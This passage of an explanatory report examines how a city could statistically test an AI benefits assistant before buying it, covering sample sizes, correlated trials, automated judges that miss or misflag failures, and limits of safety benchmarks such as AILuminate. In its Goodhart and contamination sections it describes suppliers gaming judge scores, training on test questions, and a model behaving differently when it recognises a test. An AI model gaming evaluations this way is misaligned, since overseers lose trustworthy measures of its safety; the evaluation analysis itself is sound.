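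The city can use this to check its 5% figure. With even starting odds, 2,995 clean conversations are enough only if accepting the worse assistant is at most about 4.5 times as bad as a needless delay. A council that considered accepting the worse assistant ten times as bad would need 4,602. I expect most councils would choose a ratio closer to ten, since a delay leaves residents with the service they already have.

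Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But even a single failure is evidence for the better system, because the worse one would have failed about five times. Similarly, one failure in the city's 2,995 conversations more than doubles the odds that the system's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, but the city would reject the system under its zero-failure plan. This is another argument for allowing a failure or two in a larger sample.

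Comparing two suppliers' systems takes more tests than checking one system against a limit. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference when one system fails in 1 in 100 cases and the other fails half as often. Checking one system against a limit of 1 in 100 takes 299 prompts.

### Trials that are not independent

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the result of one conversation gives no clue to the result of another. Testers can easily break this assumption by writing a few questions and rewording them many times. Suppose they write 100 seed questions and produce 30 variants of each, which gives them 3,000 transcripts that cover only 100 situations. The assistant will probably get many of a question's variants wrong if it misunderstands the rule behind the question, and all of them right if it understands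 the rule.

The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of variants per seed and ρ is the correlation between results from the same seed. With 30 variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 9.7, so the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 310 independent ones. A test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100, ten times the city's limit.

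Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate when failures are rare, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from seed to seed. Under that model, a system at the city's limit would pass the 3,000-variant test about 52% of the time. Treating the test as 310 independent trials gives 73%. Both figures are far above the 5% the city wanted. The city would do better to write 2,995 different questions and pick one phrasing of each at random, which still tests the assistant on varied phrasing.

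Published results often leave out what a reader would need to make the correction. Kaur cites a report by the AI company Anthropic, in which its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. It did say that about half the responses to one prompt were bad, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with files and other office tools, handles this better. It estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its 76 source tasks, keeping all runs from the same task together. This method wouldn't help with a test that had no failures, because every resample would have none either.

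Failures can also cluster in time. A self-driving car that enters a storm may make several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study an assessor who isn't sure whether trials are independent. In one example, the assessor starts 75% confident that a system fails in at most 1 in 100,000 uses, and wants to be confident that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor even slightly suspects that results are positively correlated, trials without failures at first raise confidence in the 1 in 10,000 bound but eventually lower it.

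Confidence can fall as a run without failures gets longer, because it becomes more plausible that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. A few isolated failures can be reassuring because they show that the tests can find failures. Salako and Zhao calculate the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, so a real assessor's confidence need not fall in this way. They find an exception for software simple enough that it might contain no faults, such as some nuclear protection systems, but language models are far from that simple.

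### Drawing trials from expected use

A system's failure rate depends on the mix of cases, so testers must use the mix that the system will meet. Wiesbrock illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and whose supplier has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the true accuracy there is 90.7%, and the second tester would have wrongly rejected the system.

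The same thing could happen to the city. Its risk budget allowed failure rates of 1 in 4,000 for simple queries about offices and forms, 1 in 500 for eligibility, and 1 in 400 for appeals. An assistant that performs exactly at those limits fails in 1 in 1,000 conversations overall when 60% are simple queries. Testers would expect it to fail in about 1 in 630 if they used equal numbers of each kind, but only about 1 in 2,200 if they made 90% of the test simple queries and split the rest evenly.

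Wiesbrock's remedy is to model the operating conditions, including how often each situation occurs, and then draw test cases at random from the model. For a railway, the model would include how often tight curves, fog and people on the track occur, both separately and together. The buyer can include this model in the contract's specification. If tests already exist in the wrong proportions, testers can sort them into the model's categories and reweight the results. Reweighting can't help with a category that has no tests, and it changes the statistical confidence, which testers must then recalculate.

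Testers often choose unusual or difficult cases. These are good for finding faults, but their failure rate isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use. The city should probably test both these and cases representative of actual use, but count only the representative ones when estimating the failure rate.

Drawing cases in proportion to how often they occur also leaves few of the uncommon ones. Only about 300 of 2,995 conversations would concern appeals, so a test with no failures would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100 for appeals. To check each of its three limits with a zero-failure plan, the city would need 11,982 simple queries, 1,497 eligibility questions and 1,197 appeals. If it tightened the limit for appeals to 1 in 1,000, it would need 2,995 appeals. Wiesbrock supports such separate tests on ethical grounds, because a train's detector could meet its average target while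 missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin.

Public benchmarks rarely resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two adversarial benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Their designers wanted them to resemble attacks, so this doesn't make them bad benchmarks. But without some reason to think a test resembles use, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use, however many trials it includes.

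### One failure in a billion

A limit of 1 in 1,000 would be far too lax for some systems. Levy and Perl apply the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹, or one failure per billion hours, to automatic brakes, and they want 99% confidence that it is met. By the exact formula, a zero-failure plan would need about 4.6 billion trials. If each trial is an hour of operation, that is about 525,000 years of testing.

Levy and Perl suggest that developers calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. They don't work out the answer. For a clean test with limit δ, the inequality requires

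*n* ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

which comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials, or 500 million times as many as the exact formula. The limit is squared because Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the fact that the results of rare failures vary very little. A computer that checked 10,000 simulated images a second could finish 4.6 billion in just over five days, but 2.3 × 10¹⁸ would take it about 7 million years. Even at the city's modest limit and 5% risk, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million conversations instead of 2,995. Levy and Perl admit that such bounds are "notoriously conservative" and might force developers to abandon safe models. At 10⁻⁹ the problem is worse than that, because no developer could finish the test.

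In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on six programs and estimated that the last fault that needed fixing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

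Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. A system that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second per test would need only 16 days of testing. Some AI systems may be closer to this case than to flight control, since a developer can run thousands of conversations in parallel. But they also pointed out that testers must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking answers is still the bottleneck for the benefits assistant.

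Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it for a billion hours first. By the same rule, 2,995 conversations without a failure give the city an even chance that the next 2,995 will also have none, and residents will have that many in just over a day. The test is still reasonable for the city, which has agreed to tolerate nearly three failures a day, but a test of this size could do little for a buyer who could tolerate none.

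Levy and Perl note that no commercial airliner is on record as having crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, the industry's standard. That record is impressive, but regulators didn't establish such a low failure rate in advance by counting clean trials. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes aviation guidance that does not rely on models that predict software reliability, because their results did not deserve confidence. Certification depends instead on how developers write and check the code. Those methods require engineers to read the program and trace each part to a requirement, which they can't do with a neural network.

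### What prior evidence and experience can add

The main reply to these arguments is that no buyer starts from complete ignorance. The city may know that the supplier has sold similar assistants to other cities, or that its engineers have tested each component. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with test results. A cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for very little: a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some good value ε. It then assumes the worst about everything else, namely that if the rate is higher than ε it is just above the limit *b*. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

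θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

If the city starts out 90% confident that the assistant fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, it needs 830 conversations without a failure to become 95% confident that the assistant meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. If it starts out 50% confident, it needs 3,270. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports a similar reduction for self-driving cars, from 275 million miles to 69 million for one claim about fatal crashes. Other claims still needed too many miles to be practical.

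A system exactly at the limit would pass an 830-conversation test about 44% of the time, so the test offers little protection if the city's confidence in the supplier is misplaced. The test would also break the city's own clause, which caps the chance of passing such a system at 5% regardless of what anyone believed beforehand. I think the city should keep the cap. Suppliers have a strong incentive to encourage optimistic beliefs, and a court can check a sample size more easily than whether the buyer was right to be 90% confident.

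Littlewood and Strigini doubted that strong prior beliefs about software were often justified. If a supplier's method has succeeded on all *n* of its earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which would be useful to the city but is far too low for anyone who needs near-certainty. The formula also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

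A safe record under different conditions can replace only some of the tests needed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through winter and must now drive in summer. If an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car itself stays the same in this example. A benefits assistant with a clean record in another city would face different rules as well as different residents.

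Operating experience is more promising when buyers collect it in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that regulators who certify a new aircraft need enough confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft flying then, not for its whole working life. If those flights go well, they become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious prediction about the next.

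Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that their argument had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, they wrote, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers could be trusted. They also suggested that some systems could begin operating under less stringent requirements, as long as everyone understood that this was a political decision about acceptable risk.

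The city could follow this advice by opening the assistant to a few thousand residents first and having caseworkers check every conversation, because complaints alone would miss too many errors. Even with perfect checking, the city would need about 30 years at a million conversations a year, all without a leak, to support the limit of 1 in 10 million for leaked records.

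## Checking that the score measures safety

The sample sizes above assume that the transcripts are marked correctly and that an assistant with good marks does less harm. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) borrows two standards from social science for checking such assumptions: reliability, the consistency of a measurement, and validity, how accurately it reflects the thing of interest. The city needs to know whether the marking matches what a careful caseworker would decide, whether a second run would give a similar score, and whether assistants with better scores cause fewer residents to lose money. A test can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a judge that approved every answer would give the same score every time, but the score wouldn't distinguish safe assistants from harmful ones.

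### When the judge is wrong

Reading 2,995 transcripts takes a caseworker about 500 hours, so the city will be tempted to use an automated judge. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the conversations with seriously wrong advice and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In a million conversations with an assistant that fails at the city's limit of 0.1%, it would flag 800 of the 1,000 failures along with 9,990 good conversations. The measured failure rate would be 1.08%, and about 93% of the flags would be false, even though the judge is right about 99% of the time. An assistant that never gave seriously wrong advice would still get about 30 flags in the 2,995-conversation test, and the city would reject it.

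Real judges can be worse than this. *SARSteer* (2025), which concerns models that take spoken input, compared a judge with human reviewers on 500 answers. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. In all 43, the model had refused the request and then added something harmless on the same subject. At the city's failure rate, only about 1 in 140 of such a judge's flags would be correct.

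Missed failures are harder to notice. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, and had people read its transcripts in full. In one batch, the agent's automated quality gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems the readers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, the readers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing.

The judge behind the gate had often recorded the problems. Across 220 conversations, 114 of its notes described faults in the customer's cart or order confirmation. The judge filed 113 of these under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no category for them, and the gate did not use the form anyway. A more capable model would not have fixed this. The city should make sure that its judge's form has a category for every kind of failure in the contract, including omissions, and that an entry there counts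 against the assistant.

### Correcting the count

If the city knows how often the judge errs, it can work back from the flags to the true failure rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here θ is the true failure rate, *q* is the share of conversations the judge flags, *s* is the share of failures it catches, and *f* is the share of good conversations it wrongly flags. For the city, the formula gives (0.01079 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate.

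When failures are rare, *q* and *f* are almost equal, so a small error in *f* can exceed the difference between them. If the judge actually flagged 1.1% of good conversations and the city believed it was 1%, the formula would give a failure rate of 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. If the judge actually flagged 0.9%, the formula would give a negative failure rate. The formula also can't correct the score from a gate that flags nothing, like the one on the ordering agent.

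The city therefore has to measure *f* very precisely, and only people can do that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. Rewritten for failure rates, it is

Var(θ) ≈ [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

where *n* is the number of conversations that only the judge marks, *m*₀ is the number of good conversations that people have checked, and *m*₁ is the number of failures that people have checked. Running the judge on more conversations shrinks the first term but does nothing to the other two. To estimate the failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the city would need people to check about 61,000 good conversations, which would take them some 10,000 hours. Without any judge, caseworkers could reach the same precision by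 reading about 3,800 transcripts chosen at random.

So the judge multiplies the human work by about 16. This is an extreme case because the city's failure rate is so low, but judges often fail to save labour at higher failure rates too. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models mark one another's answers to questions with known solutions. The judge would have reduced the number of human checks in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many human checks as using no judge.

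To compare several bidders, the city would have to measure the judge's errors separately for each one, because a judge's error rates can vary with the model it is marking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that on biology questions, the gap between *s* and *f* for one judge was 0.38 when it marked one model's answers and 0.09 when it marked another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one.

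### Using the judge as a filter

A design that takes less work uses the judge only to choose which transcripts people read. The city would hold 3,744 conversations, have caseworkers read the ones that the judge flags, and reject the assistant if they confirm a single failure. The 749 extra conversations make up for the failures that the judge misses. If the assistant's failure rate were at the limit, the judge would flag about 40 transcripts, which would take about seven hours to read.

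The city must still show that the judge catches at least 80% of failures. It can do this by giving the judge 14 conversations that caseworkers know to be seriously wrong. A judge that catches fewer than 80% of failures has less than a 5% chance of flagging all 14. If the city goes ahead only if the judge flags them all, an assistant over the limit has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, as the clause requires.

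This works only if the known failures are about as easy to spot as the real ones. If the judge caught 22% of real failures, as the ordering agent's gate did in its better batch, an assistant at the limit would pass 44% of the time. Reading unflagged transcripts at random would rarely expose the problem, since with a judge that catches 80% of failures, only about 1 in 4,900 of those transcripts contains one. The known failures should therefore come from people who have seen benefits advice go wrong, and include mistakes that someone would notice only by comparing several replies.

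Random human checks protect the estimate from a bad judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that its method stayed valid even when all the judges were biased or made the same mistakes, because validity came from the random checks. The judges affected only how many checks it needed. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), one such method, using a judge that was right 82% of the time, cut human labels by about 70% but needed 8,943 test sessions instead of 3,045. With the city's rare failures and the judge described above, even the best weighting of the judge's verdicts would reduce the number of human checks by only about 6%.

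People miss rare failures too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that reviewers become more inclined to answer "no" when what they are looking for is uncommon. This is another reason to use the filter, which raises the share of failures among the transcripts a caseworker reads from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13.

### Getting the same result twice

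Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe answer on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests produced at least one change between refusing, partly complying and complying. Some variation remained even at a temperature of zero, partly because the judge that classified the responses was inconsistent.

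One run of many different questions still gives a fair estimate of the city's average, because each resident also gets a single random answer, as long as the testers use the same settings as the live service. The contract should fix those settings in advance and limit retakes.

The contract also needs to specify the wording of the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 wordings of the judge's prompt. The safest and least safe models kept their places, but models in the middle swapped. A city choosing between two similar bids could therefore pick a different winner if the prompt were reworded.

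Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six judges on subjects closer to the city's. The judges were fairly dependable on violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where their verdicts could change after a paraphrase or translation. High agreement could also be misleading. One judge gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but only because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict. Corrected for chance, its agreement was just 0.09, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The city should ask for agreement figures corrected for chance, and for the judge's results on actual failures.

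Small changes in a user's wording can also alter the model's behaviour. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that models tended to refuse and replaced one word with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word made almost no difference. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, found models that accepted a harmless request but refused a close paraphrase of it. A resident whom the city has accused of benefit fraud might therefore ask for the appeal deadline and get either an answer or a refusal, depending on how they describe the accusation.

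### What safety benchmarks measure

A supplier may offer scores from published benchmarks instead of a test made for the city. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched a preprint library and papers from major machine-learning, language and fairness conferences for "benchmark" together with words such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They kept papers in English that introduced a relevant benchmark and read them in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after 160, and they continued to 210 to make sure. The sample is broad but not random, and they describe their counts as indications of trends.

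Only 79 of the benchmarks (38%) had definitions or measures based on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Without such a basis, it is hard to know what real quantity a score represents, or whether a ten-point gap is large. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

The review also found that 143 benchmarks (68%) tested single exchanges in isolation. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a system can pass such tests and still fail as risk builds up over a conversation. The ordering agent had faults of this kind. In one scenario, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm an order, so the agent had to check what was already in the cart. A resident might mention a new part-time job in their first message and ask about housing support in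 their fifth. Each reply could look correct by itself while the advice as a whole was wrong.

Yu and colleagues describe many safety scores as a proxy for a proxy. Benchmark designers first choose a set of prompts to stand in for safety, then summarise the model's behaviour on those prompts as a number, such as the share it refuses. Either step can make the score misleading. For example, halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm users suffer.

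Refusal rates show how misleading a safety score can be. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts with different levels of risk. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but barely distinguished dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but was better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

For the city, a higher refusal rate could even mean a worse assistant. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives a model 1 for refusing a prompt and 0 for complying fully, and many models score below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries. A benefits assistant that did its job might score badly on similar prompts. Two models got perfect scores on the same benchmark, but only because the providers' filters blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. A city that bought either model without the filter would learn nothing from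 the score.

### When payment depends on the score

A score that tracks safety well may stop doing so once somebody's income depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse when officials use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Suppose the city's judge scores answers too generously when they end by telling the resident to check with a caseworker. A supplier whose payment depends on the score could add that line to every answer and score higher without improving the advice.

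The sign of this is that the judge's scores improve while caseworkers' verdicts on the same transcripts do not. The city can respond by basing payment only on caseworkers' verdicts, which costs more, or by changing the judge from time to time, which makes scores harder to compare.

A supplier can also neglect whatever the test leaves out, even if the test has no flaw to exploit. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model of this in 1991. A worker divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the cost *C* depends only on the total. If effort on the tasks earns *b*₁ and *b*₂ per unit, the worker maximises

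*b*₁*t*₁ + *b*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

and will work on both tasks only if *b*₁ = *b*₂. If nobody can measure the second task, *b*₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first draws all the effort to it. An employer who needs both done may do better to pay a fixed wage, provided the worker has some other reason to make an effort.

The effect is probably milder in practice. Some work helps with both tasks. A supplier who corrects an outdated rule for the test also corrects it for residents whose questions the test missed. A pass mark also gives the supplier no reason to keep raising a score that is safely above it. The city should still check whether tested topics improve while others don't, which means paying caseworkers to mark some conversations that don't count towards payment. It could also choose the test topics at random after delivery, which needs a larger pool of questions, or make part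 of the price a fixed fee, which weakens the incentive to improve anything.

The crudest way to raise a score is to train the model on the test questions. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on much of the internet, which may include public tests. The usual sign of it is that a model does better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty. At the city's failure rate, this difference is very hard to detect. If the assistant failed 1 in 2,000 old questions and 1 in 1,000 new ones, testers would need about 37,000 questions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testers could detect it more easily by comparing results on very hard questions, which even good assistants often fail.

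A model may score lower on new questions because it learned the old ones or because the new ones are harder, and the gap alone doesn't show which. For example, 14 models scored on average 0.06 lower on *AIR-BENCH Live*, which has updated prompts, than on the 2024 version, with the same judge marking both.

The main remedies are tests that are hidden, refreshed or owned by the buyer:

- A hidden test stops the supplier from preparing for particular questions, and AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots' safety, keeps some of its prompts private for this reason. But the questions reach the supplier's servers the first time anyone uses them, unless the city runs the model itself. A rejected supplier also can't check whether the marking was fair, so the city may have to pay an independent expert to settle disputes.
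- A refreshed test limits the damage from leaks. If a good question takes 20 minutes to write and check, 2,995 new ones take about 1,000 hours, twice as long as marking the transcripts. Changes in the score may then come from the questions and not the assistant.
- A buyer-owned test can reflect the city's own rules and residents. The city needs staff who know the rules, and must remove personal details from any real enquiries it uses. Several cities could share the cost, but each purchase would expose the questions to more suppliers.

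The city could combine all three by drawing questions from last month's enquiries and using each only once. This would make it hard to train on the test, but a model could still behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

### What would validate a proxy

Medical researchers have long used proxies because trials that wait for deaths or strokes can take years. They often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, instead of the outcome patients care about.

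One surrogate that failed was irregular heartbeats, which predict death in people who have had a heart attack. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these heartbeats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave one of the drugs or a placebo to 1,498 patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs improved the surrogate but killed people. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

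The evidence should therefore show that harm falls when someone improves the score. It would not be enough to show that assistants with better scores tend to do less harm. Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate for stroke because, in trials, several kinds of drug lowered it and strokes fell too. Trials of only one kind would have been less convincing, since a drug can affect patients in ways that blood pressure doesn't capture. Similarly, a supplier might reduce wrong advice by correcting the assistant's source documents or by making it refuse more questions. Both would improve a score based on false statements, but residents who get no answer can also lose money.

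The city could test its proxy during a pilot. It would randomly assign residents to two versions of the assistant with different scores, then months later compare what they received with what the rules allowed them. If 1 in 50 lost at least $100 under one version and 1 in 100 under the other, about 1,800 residents in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the city would need about 37,000 in each group. It would probably have to use early versions that still made many mistakes, repay any losses it found, and then assume that the relationship between scores and losses held for better versions.

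Benchmarks rarely come with such evidence. Yu and colleagues found few that tried to link their scores to an established real-world measure. One exception they identified was MEDFAIR, which relates fairness scores to measures of clinical performance. A city that can't afford its own study can at least pay caseworkers to estimate how many dollars a resident would lose by following the system's advice. That estimate is much closer to the harm than a refusal rate is.

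## What published safety grades and pass marks tell a buyer

The city could need about 1,500 staff hours to write and mark its own test, so a supplier may suggest that the contract cite a published result instead. Two schemes are detailed enough to cite. AILuminate, a benchmark run by the non-profit association MLCommons, gives chatbots one of five safety grades. GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, sets pass marks for generative AI services.

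### How AILuminate produces a grade

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark. MLCommons hired three suppliers to write 24,000 prompts in English, then split them into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Developers can test their systems on the practice set, but the official set stays secret.

Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice, are harmful only in some settings. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, but not expert attackers. Some are direct requests for harmful material, and others use a simple trick, such as claiming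 to be from a safety researcher. Every test is one prompt and one response.

A group of language models judges the responses. MLCommons trained some of them on examples labelled by majority vote among three people. MLCommons keeps the models and the rule for combining their outputs secret, because a developer who had them could build the judge into a product as a filter and get a perfect score. It designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so the judge wrongly flags many safe responses.

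The rule for specialized advice matters most to the city. This hazard covers financial, medical, legal and electoral topics. The judge checks only whether a response gives advice and, if so, whether it includes a disclaimer, not whether the advice is correct. If the judge treated a benefits question as a legal one, it would pass an assistant that gave a resident the wrong appeal deadline and added "please consult a professional", but fail one that gave the right deadline without a disclaimer.

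The score *S* is the percentage of responses that violate the rules. For most grades, MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

*S** = *S* / *S*(reference)

To get the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which are models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores. MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gives the resulting limits for each hazard. For specialized advice they are:

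| Grade | Rule | Violating responses, specialized advice |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* of 0.1% or less | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference | up to 9.3% |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 9.3% to 27.8% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 27.8% to 55.5% |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more | 55.5% or more |

One of these limits, 55.5%, is three times the reference, so the reference is 18.5%. A system can therefore violate the rules on about 92 of the 1,000 prompts about specialized advice and still be graded "Very Good". The limit for indiscriminate weapons is 12.2%, or about 1 prompt in 8. Few buyers would guess that "Very Good" allows so many violations, though the true rates are probably lower because the judge readily flags safe responses.

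### The published grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English-language safety grades for 15 systems. None was graded Excellent, four were Very Good (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 MoE), eight were Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two were Fair, and one, OLMo 7b, was Poor. These models all date from 2024, so a supplier bidding in late 2026 will probably offer a system that isn't listed.

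The grade depends on the whole system, not just the model, and on the language tested. Mistral Large 24.11 was Fair by itself but Good with a filter on its output. With the filter, it was Very Good in MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, while Gemma 2 9b was only Good in French. A grade may be missing because the provider refused to allow it. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports that the providers of three eligible systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results.

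MLCommons has given conflicting information about which version of its AILuminate safety benchmark is current. In mid-2026, its main page described version 1.0, while its FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, described version 1.1. The main page also listed Chinese both as an available language and as one still in development. The Chinese results that MLCommons has published come from a version 0.5 demonstration that hides the systems' names. MLCommons also has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, also from MLCommons, reports that the whole family of benchmarks had covered 109 models. A contract that required "a Very Good grade on AILuminate" would leave the parties to argue about which test it meant.

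### When the reference moves

U.S. No. 2 corn may contain at most 5% damaged kernels, however good the neighbours' crops are. An AILuminate grade below Excellent has no fixed limit of this kind. The highest rate of violating responses that still earns "Very Good" differs between the editions, and the Chinese figures below come from MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*:

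| Hazard | English, v1.0 | French, v1.0 | Chinese, v0.5 demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 11.3% | 13.8% | 22.8% |
| Defamation | 9.0% | 6.3% | 16.0% |
| Hate | 5.6% | 4.9% | 16.5% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 12.2% | 15.1% | 29.8% |

For specialized advice, the Chinese reference violation rate was about 42%. The threshold for a Poor grade is three times the reference rate, which here is more than 100%, so even a system that broke the rules on every prompt would be graded Fair. The same is true of 9 of the 12 hazards in the Chinese demonstration.

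Suppose the city's contract requires "Very Good" for specialized advice, and the assistant violates the rules on 8% of those prompts. It passes because its rate is 0.43 times the English reference of 18.5%. MLCommons then issues a new version, in which the reference falls to 10% because small open models have improved. The ratio is now 0.8, the grade drops to Good, and the supplier is in breach even though the assistant is as safe as before. If the reference instead rose to 42%, the assistant could violate the rules more than twice as often and still comply.

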